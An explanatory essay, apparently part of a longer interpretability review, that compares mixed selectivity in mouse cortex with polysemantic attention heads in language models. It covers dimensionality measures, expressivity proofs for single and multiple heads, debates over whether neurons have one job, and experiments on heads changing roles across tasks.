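Mixed selectivity can occur without high dimensionality. In the same model, the networks' activity had a dimensionality of only about 2 in choices between two goods and about 3 in choices among three. Mixing adds dimensions only if it is nonlinear and differs from neuron to neuron.

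### Forty-three regions of mouse cortex

To avoid differences between studies, Posani and colleagues compared many brain regions in one species during one task. They used recordings from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose members train mice in the same way. A striped pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to move it to the centre and get water. In each block of trials, the pattern appears on one side 80% of the time, so keeping track of the block helps the mouse.

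The first version of the study, a preprint from November 2024, covers 13,733 neurons in 43 regions. *Nature* published the final version on 15 July 2026, according to the blog post *The Brain as a Network of Meaning*. The preprint tested each region for categories as follows:

1. A regression predicted each neuron's activity from eight variables: the block, the pattern's side and contrast, the mouse's choice, the outcome, wheel movement, whisking and licking. This gave every neuron a profile of eight numbers.
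2. A clustering algorithm sorted the region's neurons into groups with similar profiles. The silhouette score then measured how much closer neurons were to their own group than to the nearest other one.
3. Posani and colleagues repeated the clustering on artificial neurons drawn from a single cloud with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, but no groups. A region counted as categorical only if its score was clearly higher than theirs.

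The last step is essential because the algorithm always returns groups. When Posani and colleagues sorted the neurons, even the artificial populations seemed to contain groups. One prefrontal region also seemed to contain them, but they were no more distinct than those in the artificial data.

The only three regions that passed were the primary visual area, the primary auditory area, and the upper-limb part of primary somatosensory cortex. Clustering tended to be weaker in regions further from the senses in the cortical hierarchy (rank correlation of −0.63). Categories reappeared when the researchers pooled neurons from the whole cortex, because regions differ from one another even where the neurons inside them don't form groups. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, Posani compares this to an electoral map, on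 which whole areas vote alike but each contains a mix of opinions.

Even the three categorical regions offer little evidence that each neuron represents only one variable. In the primary visual area, some groups of neurons mainly tracked the block or whisking, but another tracked a combination of the pattern's side, its contrast and the mouse's choice. Posani and colleagues also report that the groups weren't well separated.

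The negative results are less certain than the positive ones. The clustering test required at least 50 suitable neurons, so it couldn't cover all 43 regions. In the preprint's visual and auditory modules, only the two primary areas had enough neurons, and both were categorical. Several other parts of primary somatosensory cortex qualified but failed the test, so being a primary sensory area isn't enough to produce categories. The test also averages over each region, so it could miss a small group of specialists among many diverse neurons.

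The profiles are also incomplete, since the regression explained on average about 16% of the variance in a neuron's activity. Some of the rest is noise, but some may reflect unmeasured variables. A neuron that seems to respond to a mixture of the eight variables could instead be responding to a single unmeasured one.

### How clusters limit dimensionality

Posani and colleagues also worked out how categories limit dimensionality. If every neuron in a group has exactly the same profile, the group is equivalent to one large neuron, so a population with k such groups can have at most k dimensions, however many neurons it contains. If profiles vary within the groups, the dimensionality can exceed k.

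They measured dimensionality with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the activity along its principal components, the ratio is

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

which equals n when the variance is spread evenly over n directions and 1 when it all lies along one. For M conditions, k groups in random positions and a spread of σ within each group, they derived a maximum of

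$$PR_{\max} = M\,\frac{k(1+\sigma^2)^2}{1 + M + k(1+\sigma^2)^2}$$

With 16 conditions and four groups of identical neurons, this gives about 3.0. The maximum is 4.3 at σ = 0.5 and 7.8 at σ = 1. A population can therefore have recognisable categories and still gain many dimensions from differences between neurons within a category.

The formula fit the recordings fairly well. The measured ratios rose with the predicted ones at a slope of 1.03, although the standard error of 0.28 makes that estimate imprecise. The participation ratio itself increased from sensory to cognitive regions.

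### Nearly every region is highly separable

The participation ratio gives little weight to directions with low variance, so it can be low even when a readout can distinguish the conditions in many ways. Posani and colleagues therefore also measured shattering dimensionality. They considered every way to split the conditions into two equal groups and measured the fraction of these splits that a linear readout can decode. Four conditions allow three such splits. If the neural responses to the four conditions lie evenly along a line, a readout can separate only the first two from the last two, so the score is one third. If the responses form a tetrahedron, a readout can decode all three splits, so the score is 1.

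The score was about 0.9 or higher in almost all regions. It was equally high in sensory and cognitive regions, and in regions with and without categories.

"Near the maximum" is relative to what each region encodes. Posani and colleagues started with 16 conditions, made from combinations of the pattern's side, its contrast, the block and whisking, and merged any that a readout couldn't tell apart. This left 5 conditions in one somatosensory region and 16 in a motor region. A perfect score is much harder to reach with 16 conditions, because they can be split into equal halves in 6,435 ways. Merging doesn't guarantee a high score, since four points on a line are all distinguishable and still score one third. But the standard for a successful split was lenient, since the readout had to be right only 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

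The wording of the claim has changed accordingly. The preprint's title calls the representations "always high-dimensional", which fits shattering dimensionality better than the participation ratio. *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy* (Posani, 2026), a later talk abstract, instead describes all regions as maximally separable once one accounts for the information they encode.

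Brains may mix signals for reasons other than flexibility. Posani and colleagues point out that networks with random nonlinear connections already produce high-dimensional activity, so high separability may be a default property of such networks. Anne Churchland, a neurobiologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who helped produce the recordings, similarly suggested to The Transmitter that a brain is easier to build if its wiring doesn't have to be precise. Flexibility might then be a useful by-product. The fall in dimensionality when monkeys make mistakes is better evidence that the extra dimensions matter for behaviour, but it is still correlational.

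Neuroscientists also disagree about how much weight to put on dimensionality. *Dimensionality*, a September 2026 essay in The Transmitter, warns that overemphasizing one interpretation of the concept could mislead the field.

### One simple task, one species

The mouse survey's main limitation is that it used a simple task, turning a wheel towards a pattern, which the mice had often kept practising long after they learned it. Posani and colleagues acknowledge that animals performing several tasks might show more categories. They cite work by Dubreuil and colleagues on artificial recurrent networks, in which complex tasks required specialised groups of units but simple tasks didn't. The survey may therefore have missed categories because its task didn't require them.

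Theoretical work also gives reasons to expect specialisation. Under some assumptions, a population with a separate group of neurons for each variable can do the same computations as a mixed one with less energy and fewer connections. Given these advantages, Posani and colleagues find it surprising that they saw so few categories. One possible explanation they offer is that the energy saved may be too small to matter compared with what the brain uses anyway.

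The results also come only from mouse cortex. Stefano Fusi, a Columbia neuroscientist, was a senior author on both the monkey and mouse analyses. He told the Zuckerman Institute that the team is working with Ueli Rutishauser's group at Caltech to see whether human neurons behave similarly. Fusi also said that neurons might respond differently in more emotional, realistic situations.

### What a label on a neuron can leave out

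Fusi accepts that specialised neurons exist but considers them exceptions. "Don't reduce everything to the label you attach to neurons," Fusi told The Transmitter, while accepting that categories can help scientists simplify and explain their work. The variation that a label leaves out may be part of how the population computes. The mathematics partly supports this, because differences between neurons with the same label are what raise the dimensionality above the number of groups.

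A label may also fail because it names the information a neuron stores instead of the computation it performs. In 2026 Yuma Osako, Mriganka Sur, Timothy Buschman and colleagues recorded from mice that had to judge whether two tones were the same. According to Life Science Network's *Flexible brain circuits can switch between different tasks* (2026), a group of prefrontal neurons stored the first tone while the mouse waited for the second, and then stored the planned action. The label "tone memory neuron" would be correct only for the first delay. Osako describes the cells as performing the same computation, holding something in memory, on different kinds of information. Neurons in parietal cortex, by contrast, appeared to store only the tone, though they might also store kinds of information that this task didn't test.

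Some findings hold even when neurons are allowed to have several roles. An earlier study of mouse orbitofrontal cortex assigned each neuron a single decision variable. It found that upper and deeper layers represent different variables, and that values are apparently compared in the deeper layers. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex is Agnostic*, repeated the analysis with a regression that could assign several variables to a neuron. The organisation of the layers did not depend on limiting each neuron to one variable, which shows that a label can be too simple for an individual neuron and still lead to the right conclusion about its population.

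## Does the neuroscience argument apply to attention heads?

Interpretability researchers often treat polysemanticity and mixed selectivity as the same thing. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes mixed selectivity as the usual neuroscience name for polysemanticity. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) links the two and cites the theory that nonlinear mixing makes a population's activity flexible and high-dimensional. If this carries over to attention heads, a head with several jobs might be good design. The argument has four premises:

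1. Mixing several variables in one unit raises the dimensionality of a population's activity.
2. Higher dimensionality lets a simple readout perform more classifications.
3. The components that read a head's output are simple readouts.
4. Heads resemble neurons in the ways that matter here.

If the neuroscience argument applies to attention heads, we should expect heads to have several roles and the mixing to be useful. The argument works fairly well for heads that combine several variables into one condition. It is much weaker for heads that switch between unrelated jobs, which are the heads that cause problems for head labels.

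### Switching between jobs adds little

Mixing functions in one unit raises dimensionality only if the mixing is nonlinear. The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 links the tokens of a year in some places and line breaks in others. If it writes the results along separate directions, and the two jobs never interfere with each other, its output is a sum of two separate responses, so the mixing is linear. Two units with one job each would give later layers the same information.

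The softmax complicates this when both jobs are active at once, because they share a fixed amount of attention. Suppose the first job needs information from position p and the second from position r. If a position holds the information its job needs, it has a score of 4 and supplies a value of 1 along that job's direction. Otherwise, it has a score of 0 and supplies nothing. The same is true of the first token of the text.

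| Information at p | Information at r | Output for first job | Output for second job |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| yes | no | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| no | yes | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| yes | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |

This head has nonlinear mixed selectivity by the neuroscientists' test, since its output for the first job falls by about half when the second job is also active. But the nonlinearity doesn't let a linear readout compute XOR. Adding the two outputs gives 0, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.99, and no threshold picks out only the middle two. Other weightings also fail, and they would still fail if the head were larger.

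### The limit for one head with a fixed query

To see why, let a and b be two bits carried by two earlier tokens, and suppose the query is the same for every input. Write D_ab for the sum of the exponentiated attention scores, and N_ab for the sum of the value vectors weighted by those exponentials. The head's output is then h_ab = N_ab / D_ab. Each token's contribution to either sum depends only on its own bit, so

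$$N_{00} + N_{11} = N_{01} + N_{10}, \qquad D_{00} + D_{11} = D_{01} + D_{10} = T$$

Substituting N_ab = D_ab h_ab and dividing by T gives

$$\frac{D_{00}}{T}\,h_{00} + \frac{D_{11}}{T}\,h_{11} = \frac{D_{01}}{T}\,h_{01} + \frac{D_{10}}{T}\,h_{10}$$

The left side lies on the line segment between h₀₀ and h₁₁, and the right side lies on the segment between h₀₁ and h₁₀. The two segments therefore meet, so no flat surface can separate h₀₀ and h₁₁ from h₀₁ and h₁₀. The softmax can distort the square that two pure neurons would produce, but all four corners stay in the same plane.

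*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a single head with a fixed query and a linear readout can compute exactly the linear threshold functions, which check whether a weighted sum of the input bits reaches a threshold. For two bits, that is 14 of the 16 functions, the same number that pure neurons allow. So in this setting, a single head's mixing doesn't increase what a linear readout can compute. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, derived most of the paper's theorems, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

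Adding heads to an attention layer lets it compute functions that widening its existing heads would not, because each head has its own softmax. For two bits, one head can compute AND while another computes OR, and the readout gets XOR by subtracting AND from OR. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, proved that k heads can compute the XOR of k bits but not of k + 1 bits, even if the heads have unlimited dimensions and numerical precision.

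Viswanathan and colleagues also give the exact number of heads needed for any function that depends only on how many of the bits are 1. The number of heads equals the number of times the answer changes as the number of 1s rises from zero to the maximum. With five bits, "at least three are 1" takes one head, "exactly two are 1" takes two, and XOR takes five.

The closest parallel to the benefit of mixed neurons is therefore a layer of heads with different attention patterns, whether or not any of them has several jobs. Viswanathan and colleagues began with an example in a small transformer trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. A linear readout could decode parity (whether a number is odd or even) only weakly from any one head, but almost perfectly from the heads combined. This fits the view that computations are spread across heads better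 than it fits the view that each head does several jobs.

### Two jobs that need the same tokens

A head can struggle to do two jobs that need different attention patterns over the same tokens. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* studies a head that reads a list of whole numbers between 1 and M. Linear readouts of the head's output must report both the smallest and the largest number. One head can easily do either task alone. To find the smallest number, for example, it can give small numbers much more attention than large ones. But that pattern gives little attention to the largest number, which the other task needs.

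The paper proves that one head can do both tasks only if its value vectors are very large or very precise. For a list of n numbers,

$$d\,(1 + p + \log_2 \ell) \;\ge\; \min\!\left\{\left\lfloor 1 + \sqrt{M-1} \right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor \tfrac{n-1}{2} \right\rfloor\right\}$$

where d is the number of dimensions, p is the number of binary digits after the point and ℓ is the maximum length of a value vector. The left side is roughly the number of bits available to store a value vector. If M rises from about a million to about 100 million, the minimum for long lists rises from 1,001 to 10,001. With one head for each task, the paper's construction needs only 111 dimensions per head in the first case and 148 in the second, and every entry is a whole number.

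So the theory predicts that a head should specialise when its jobs need different attention at the same position, but it gives no reason to specialise when the jobs arise at different positions. The line-width head fits this, since its jobs never arise at the same token. That explains why combining them does little harm, but not what the model gains from it, except perhaps saving a head.

### When the query changes with the input

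All these limits assume a fixed query, which is reasonable for a special token at the end of the input. In a language model, the query comes from the residual stream at the current position, so it changes with the text.

*Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* describes a task in which the model sees two items, then a 1 or a 2, then a fixed final token, and must return the first or second item accordingly. A single head with a linear readout provably can't do this at the final token. The proof no longer applies if the model may answer at the position of the 1 or 2, because the query there can depend on which item to return.

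A varying query also lets one head compute XOR. Suppose that the current token carries bit a and an earlier token carries bit b, and that the score between them is

$$s = 4\,(2a - 1)(2b - 1)$$

which is 4 if the bits match and −4 if they differ. If the only alternative is the first token, with a score of 0 and nothing to contribute, the head puts a weight of 0.98 on the earlier token when the bits match and 0.02 when they don't. The earlier token always supplies the same value, so a readout can tell from the size of the output whether the bits match. The interaction term from the neuroscience test is about 1.9, which makes this a strong case of nonlinear mixed selectivity.

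The QK circuit makes such combinations easy because it multiplies a query from the current position by a key from an earlier one. In *Tracing Feature Circuits* (2026), nuppal approximates the queries and keys in GPT-2's heads as sums of learned features, with about 10 to 20 active per token. Multiplying a query by a key then gives 100 to 400 pairs of features, each of which can raise or lower the attention score.

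The best counterpart of a nonlinear mixed neuron is therefore a head whose attention depends on a match between two things, such as an induction head. But induction heads are compatible with the view that each head has one function, because "attend to what followed an earlier copy of the current token" is a single rule. The neuron that fires when two tones differ is similarly ambiguous, since it can count as either mixed or pure. The neuroscience argument gives a good reason to expect heads that combine variables, but a much weaker reason to expect heads that do unrelated things.

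### What reads a head's output

The final conversion to logits reads a head's output linearly, apart from a rescaling step, so a name mover's direct effect on the next token is close to the theory's readout. MLPs and later heads also read that output, but in more complicated ways. Each MLP applies a nonlinear function to many combinations of its inputs. Later heads multiply queries by keys, which makes their attention scores at least quadratic in their inputs.

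A more powerful reader reduces the need for several heads. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* proves that, with fixed queries, a layer of H heads whose output goes into a polynomial of degree D can compute the XOR of n bits only if

$$D \times H \ge n$$

and that heads meeting this bound exist. For six bits, a linear readout needs six heads, a quadratic one needs three, and a polynomial of degree six needs only one. A model could therefore get the nonlinearity it needs from later layers, whatever its heads do.

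Recent work also suggests that models can process directions in the residual stream in complicated ways. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model toward four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered the model toward one task, but toward an unrelated third task when added together. Hewitt searched for vectors with these effects, so the results are better evidence of what later layers can do with an input than of what they usually do with a head's output. Hewitt accepts that linear probes and simple steering often work well.

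Even in the brain, mixing may have benefits besides a better linear readout. *A Survey on Reservoir Computing and its Interdisciplinary Applications* (2023) cites a report of mixed selectivity in cases where it didn't make linear decoding more useful for behaviour, and suggests that the benefit may be a more reliable and efficient code. Mixing in a head could conceivably have the same kind of benefit, but we would need evidence about noise and errors to show this, rather than a count of classifications.

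### A head is more like a small population than a neuron

The argument's biggest problem is that it compares a head to a neuron. An MLP neuron can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). But a head in GPT-2 small can write in 64 independent directions, so it can keep several functions separate by itself.

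Nor is a head just a bundle of 64 neurons. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so it makes sense to ask what a particular neuron responds to. Nothing similar happens to the 64 numbers in a head's value vector. For any invertible 64 by 64 matrix M,

$$W_O W_V = (W_O M^{-1})(M W_V)$$

so someone could replace the value and output matrices with the two in brackets, changing every number in the value vector, and the head would behave exactly as before. It is therefore meaningless to ask whether the seventeenth number has pure or mixed selectivity. We can only ask what the head's subspaces do.

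In this respect a head is more like a small population of neurons, and a head with several jobs is about as surprising as a patch of cortex involved in several behaviours. Mixed selectivity in single cells is little evidence for or against heads having several jobs. The comparison with a population is also imperfect. Cells in a brain region can have different inputs, but all 64 directions in a head share one attention pattern, so every part of the head's output draws on the same tokens in the same proportions.

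Some researchers compare heads to a brain mechanism instead of a single neuron. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (2024) trained small transformers on a memory task and likened the result to gating, in which circuits linking frontal cortex and the striatum control what enters and leaves working memory. In one model, the heads in the second layer put 70.2% of their attention on the place where the model had last stored the item it needed. Unlike a comparison to a neuron's tuning, the comparison to gating captures how heads control which information moves where.

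### Mixed units with separable functions

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) found that functions can be separable even when each unit contributes to several of them. They trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on 11 tasks from cognitive science. They then compared two tasks that have little in common, one that requires responding in the opposite direction from a stimulus and one that requires judging which of two stimuli is stronger.

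Saha and colleagues looked for a double dissociation at several levels. They first tried to divide the units into separate groups for the two tasks. They then allowed a rotation of the whole activity space, which can turn a mixture of many units into a single coordinate, and finally a more general linear map whose directions needn't be perpendicular. At each level, they removed the part assigned to one task, ran the network and measured the harm to performance on both tasks. Their index is higher when removing each part harms performance on its assigned task and spares the other.

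| How the functions are divided | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| By unit, according to each unit's activity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By unit, after searching for a better grouping | not listed here | 0.08 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In networks whose units apply the nonlinear function softplus to their inputs, 74% of units specialised in one of the two tasks, so removing whole units worked well. In networks that use tanh instead, only 30% did, and removing them damaged the other task too much. The rotation and the linear map still revealed subspaces that the researchers could remove more selectively.

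The evidence from tanh networks is good because it comes from ablation on held-out data, but an index of 0.47 still leaves plenty of overlap. The two tasks also share no computational requirements, so they should be easier to separate than most pairs.

Saha and colleagues found a similar pattern in vision and language models. In the vision transformer Swin-Base, they looked for one subspace that represents an image's content and another that represents its artistic style. When they could only sort units into groups, the style subspace was about 1.1 times as good as the content subspace at finding images in the same style. Allowing a rotation raised this to 7.2 times, and allowing a general linear map raised it to 16.1 times. In language models, subspaces for syntax and meaning also separated much better than groups of units did.

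These results are weaker evidence about function because they come from searching for similar images or sentences rather than from removing a subspace and testing the model's behaviour. Saha and colleagues suggest that experiment as a next step. They also studied the output of whole layers, so their results don't show that any individual head contains separable functions.

The main lesson for attention heads is that even if a head has several jobs, an intervention on it doesn't necessarily affect all of them. A researcher might be able to remove the output directions for one job and leave the rest. But this wouldn't fully separate jobs that compete for attention. Even with all of the first job's output removed, the head still gives the same weight to the tokens used for that job, which leaves less for the tokens used for the second.

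### Useful, forced or accidental

A head may have several functions for reasons unrelated to better computation. Researchers have proposed at least three explanations for such mixing in artificial networks, mostly in work on neurons and features.

Mixing might help a network compute. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Hänni and colleagues proved that superposition can help a network emulate circuits efficiently. This is the closest of the three to the neuroscience argument, but here mixing fits more computation into a limited space rather than giving a linear readout new classifications.

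It might also be a compromise forced by limited capacity. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies how training divides a model's limited capacity among features. The best solution tends to give important features their own dimensions and make less important ones share. Sharing helps the model as a whole, but it also has a drawback. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe one likely result, "interference weights", which connect components only because they pass through the same crowded space and which they define as either irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

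Mixing can even be an accident of training, so it needn't have any benefit. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that even when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own, random starting weights can lead several features to develop in the same neuron. Noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can then keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues established this in simplified models and also observed it in trained ones.

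Training models with more heads could help distinguish these explanations. If limited capacity causes the mixing, jobs should separate as heads are added. If the mixing is accidental, some of it should remain, and which jobs share a head should vary with the random starting weights. If mixing helps computation, separating the jobs should make the model worse even when it has heads to spare.

There is some evidence that limited capacity leads heads to combine functions. When Voita and colleagues pruned translation models, positional heads began to track syntax as other heads were removed. These functions had been more separate when the models had spare heads.

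*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports an example of reuse. Components from a model that could add were inserted into a larger one, which then learned both addition and subtraction. Most of the inserted components came to serve both operations, and those that had handled carrying adapted to borrowing. Similar reuse appeared in models that learned both operations from scratch, which suggests that it wasn't just a result of starting with an addition model. Carrying and borrowing are closely related, so it may be more accurate to say that the model learned one operation with two uses. It is harder to make that argument about years and line breaks.

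For most heads with several jobs, there isn't enough evidence to choose among these explanations. Nonlinear mixing can be useful in a population of neurons, but that doesn't establish that the mixing in any of these heads is useful.

### The claim that most neurons have one job

In late 2026, several researchers questioned whether artificial neurons mix unrelated functions as much as the field had believed. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that early researchers misread much of the evidence for this mixing, which is called polysemanticity. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a "pole". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

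Cammarata explains many apparent mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect new, related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had unrelated jobs. This explanation resembles the defence of broad labels for heads and carries the same risk, because almost any two uses can look related after the fact. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing.

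A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested this more systematically and found that most neurons in another Qwen model have either one kind of use or one that matters far more than the others. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text. Tigges and colleagues still accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that MLP neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder.

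In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined neurons' outputs and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Inputs with little in common can lead a neuron to the same output. One neuron in a Llama model, for example, promotes "John" both when the text is about a password cracker called John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels.

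*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) disputes that this makes language models easy to read. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This doesn't refute Cammarata's estimate, because a neuron can have one job even if a model uses hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time. But it suggests that reading a large model neuron by neuron would still be a lot of work.

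Even if the claim about neurons is right, it may not apply to attention heads. An MLP neuron always writes along the same line, so an analysis of its output can find at most one direction and its opposite. The "John" neuron looks simple in such an analysis because it can't write "John" for one input and something unrelated for another. A head can, because its output depends on which tokens it attends to and what it reads from them.

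Features might also have less need to share neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress extra features into the residual stream and not into MLP neurons, partly because compressing them everywhere would create too much interference. If so, each neuron could represent one feature even while many features share the residual stream, which heads read from and write to. This doesn't settle whether that sharing gives each head more functions.

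Researchers at Goodfire, the company behind Cammarata's and Tigges's work, seem to expect attention to be harder to interpret than MLPs. According to *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast summary from The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, regards MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable but expects attention to require parameter decomposition, which divides the weights into simpler parts. Shone and Dunlap's measure would also need adjusting for heads. A head that writes two unrelated concepts at once may put them in separate subspaces, so a high rate wouldn't by itself mean that later layers confuse them.

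## Does a head keep its role when the inputs or the task change?

If a head has one function, a label based on one task should predict what the head does in another. If it has several separable jobs, the label will sometimes fail because the head is doing a different job. If models spread computations across heads, a head's contribution can change with what the other heads do. Experiments show that heads change roles fairly often. It is harder to tell which view this supports, because a head can reverse its effect on the answer while following the same rule.

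### One circuit, two tasks

An early criticism of circuit research was that a circuit for one task might reveal nothing about any other. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested this in GPT-2 medium, which is larger than GPT-2 small. They found the Mary and John circuit there too and compared it with the circuit for a task about colours. In that task, the model might be given a list containing a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then have to name the pencil's colour.

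In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and late "mover" heads copy a word from the context. Between these, the Mary and John task uses inhibition heads, which steer the movers away from the repeated name, while the colour task uses "content gatherer" heads, which collect information from the question and steer the movers towards the right object. Of the 32 heads that mattered most in either task, 25 (78%) mattered in both. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover mattered only in the Mary and John task, and three content gatherers mattered only in the colour task.

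Some of this overlap is unsurprising because both tasks end with the model copying a word from a short list. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) similarly acknowledges that the heads shared by its two yes/no tasks might handle the answer and not the evidence. But Merullo and colleagues point out that the circuit GPT-2 small uses to compare numbers has almost nothing in common with its Mary and John circuit.

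The inhibition heads dropped out in the colour task. They were still active, but they attended to right and wrong colours alike, so their output didn't help the model choose between them. GPT-2 Medium always chose one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. When Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

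The researchers had to know the answer to choose which colours the heads should attend to, so the gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, and redirecting this head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The inhibition heads are better evidence because they work mainly through the movers. Redirecting them alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the movers attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the Mary and John circuit. What the inhibition heads write therefore seems to have the same effect in both tasks, and their role changed because they attended to different things. But "attends to repeated names" would be a bad label for them, since the colours they attended to had appeared only once.

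### Where a change of role can come from

A head's weights don't change between tasks, so it always computes the same function of its inputs. When we ask whether its operation has changed, we are really asking whether one short rule describes that function in both tasks. A head's direct effect on the answer is roughly

$$e = \sum_{j} A_j\, u^{\top} W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where u is the direction in the residual stream that favours the correct answer over an alternative. The effect can change because earlier layers supply different vectors x_j, because the head attends to different positions, or because a different answer is correct and u points elsewhere. None of these requires a new rule. A head that copies "Paris" from earlier in the text helps if the question is about France and hurts if it is about Japan. Copy suppression can also help or hurt, depending on the text.

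The formula leaves out indirect effects. A head's role can change because later heads and MLPs respond differently to the same vector.

### Writers and cancellers

Some heads carry information about which task a prompt's examples demonstrate. Researchers can sum the average outputs of a few such heads to make a "function vector". Adding this vector while the model processes an unrelated prompt can make the model perform the task, such as giving antonyms. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that many candidate function-vector heads work against the correct answer.

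The experiments used three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt gave four pairs of numbers labelled A or B, then a fifth pair to label. In one task the hidden rule was a comparison, such as whether the numbers add up to more than 7. In the other, it was whether their sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Wang's method had three steps:

1. Find heads whose direct contribution to the correct label depends on the labels in the examples, and add those with the largest contributions overall.
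2. Change the rule in the examples but keep the final pair, and use path patching to measure how much of the resulting change in the answer each head carries. A head is a "writer" if it carries at least 5% in the right direction and a "canceller" if it carries at least 5% in the wrong direction.
3. Remove each group on 500 new prompts.

Across the six combinations of model and task, Wang assigned the writer role 54 times and the canceller role 27 times, counting a head twice if it qualified in both tasks. Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy in all six cases, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Removing both groups at once can make them appear to do nothing. In the smallest model's comparison task, the correct label's advantage in log probability fell by 0.25 without the writers, rose by 0.29 without the cancellers and hardly changed with both groups removed.

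The evidence for the accuracy gains is weaker than the evidence that the two groups exist. When Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with averages instead of zeros, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +7.4 points. Doing the same to the writers raised accuracy by 4.0 to 8.8 points on the divisibility task, although writers are supposed to help. The models were right only 55% to 61% of the time before ablation. If the numbers and divisors were drawn evenly, about 71% of the sums in the divisibility task would not be divisible, so anything that pushed a model towards answering "not divisible" would make it look better at the task. The effects on log probability were more consistent: in all six cases, with either kind of ablation, removing writers lowered the correct label's log probability and removing cancellers raised it.

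Both groups kept their roles when Wang switched between the comparison and divisibility tasks. Wang then tested the smallest model's groups on prompts about capital cities and antonyms. The cancellers still worked against the correct capital. On antonyms, however, the comparison task's six cancellers helped the correct answer, since removing them lowered its logit by 1.56.

It isn't clear which heads caused this reversal. The group of six includes the three cancellers from the divisibility task, which made almost no difference on antonyms. The reversal must therefore come from the other three heads or from removing all six at once. Head 11.4, the strongest canceller in both original tasks, did reverse its effect, but removing it alone lowered the correct antonym's logit by only 0.069, less than a twentieth of the group's effect.

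The reversal also does not show that head 11.4 has two operations. In the original tasks, almost all of its harmful contribution came from the labels in the examples. In the antonym task, both the labels and the correct answer are ordinary words. This changes the vectors the head reads and the direction u, which could reverse the head's effect even if its rule stayed the same. Wang notes that the experiment changed the task and the form of the answer together, and that future work could vary them separately.

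### The same facts, a different question

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, removed one of these explanations by holding the facts in the prompt fixed. Each prompt used made-up names and stated whether A was linked to B, B to C, and A to C. One version of the prompt asked whether A was linked to C through B, and the other asked only whether A was linked to C directly.

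Researchers selected three heads in each of five models: two sizes of Falcon-H1 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B. They nudged one head's output up and down along a fixed direction and measured how later heads responded. They call this response the head's influence. Changing the question changed these influences in every model. In the smaller Falcon model, for example, the first selected head's influence on the third more than doubled.

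The paper also reports that the pattern of influence changed more than the pattern of importance, which is how much each component matters for the answer. This comparison is weak evidence about heads, because at least 97.8% of the measured importance comes from a point in the residual stream. Among the three heads alone, influence changed more than importance in two of the four models tested and less in the other two.

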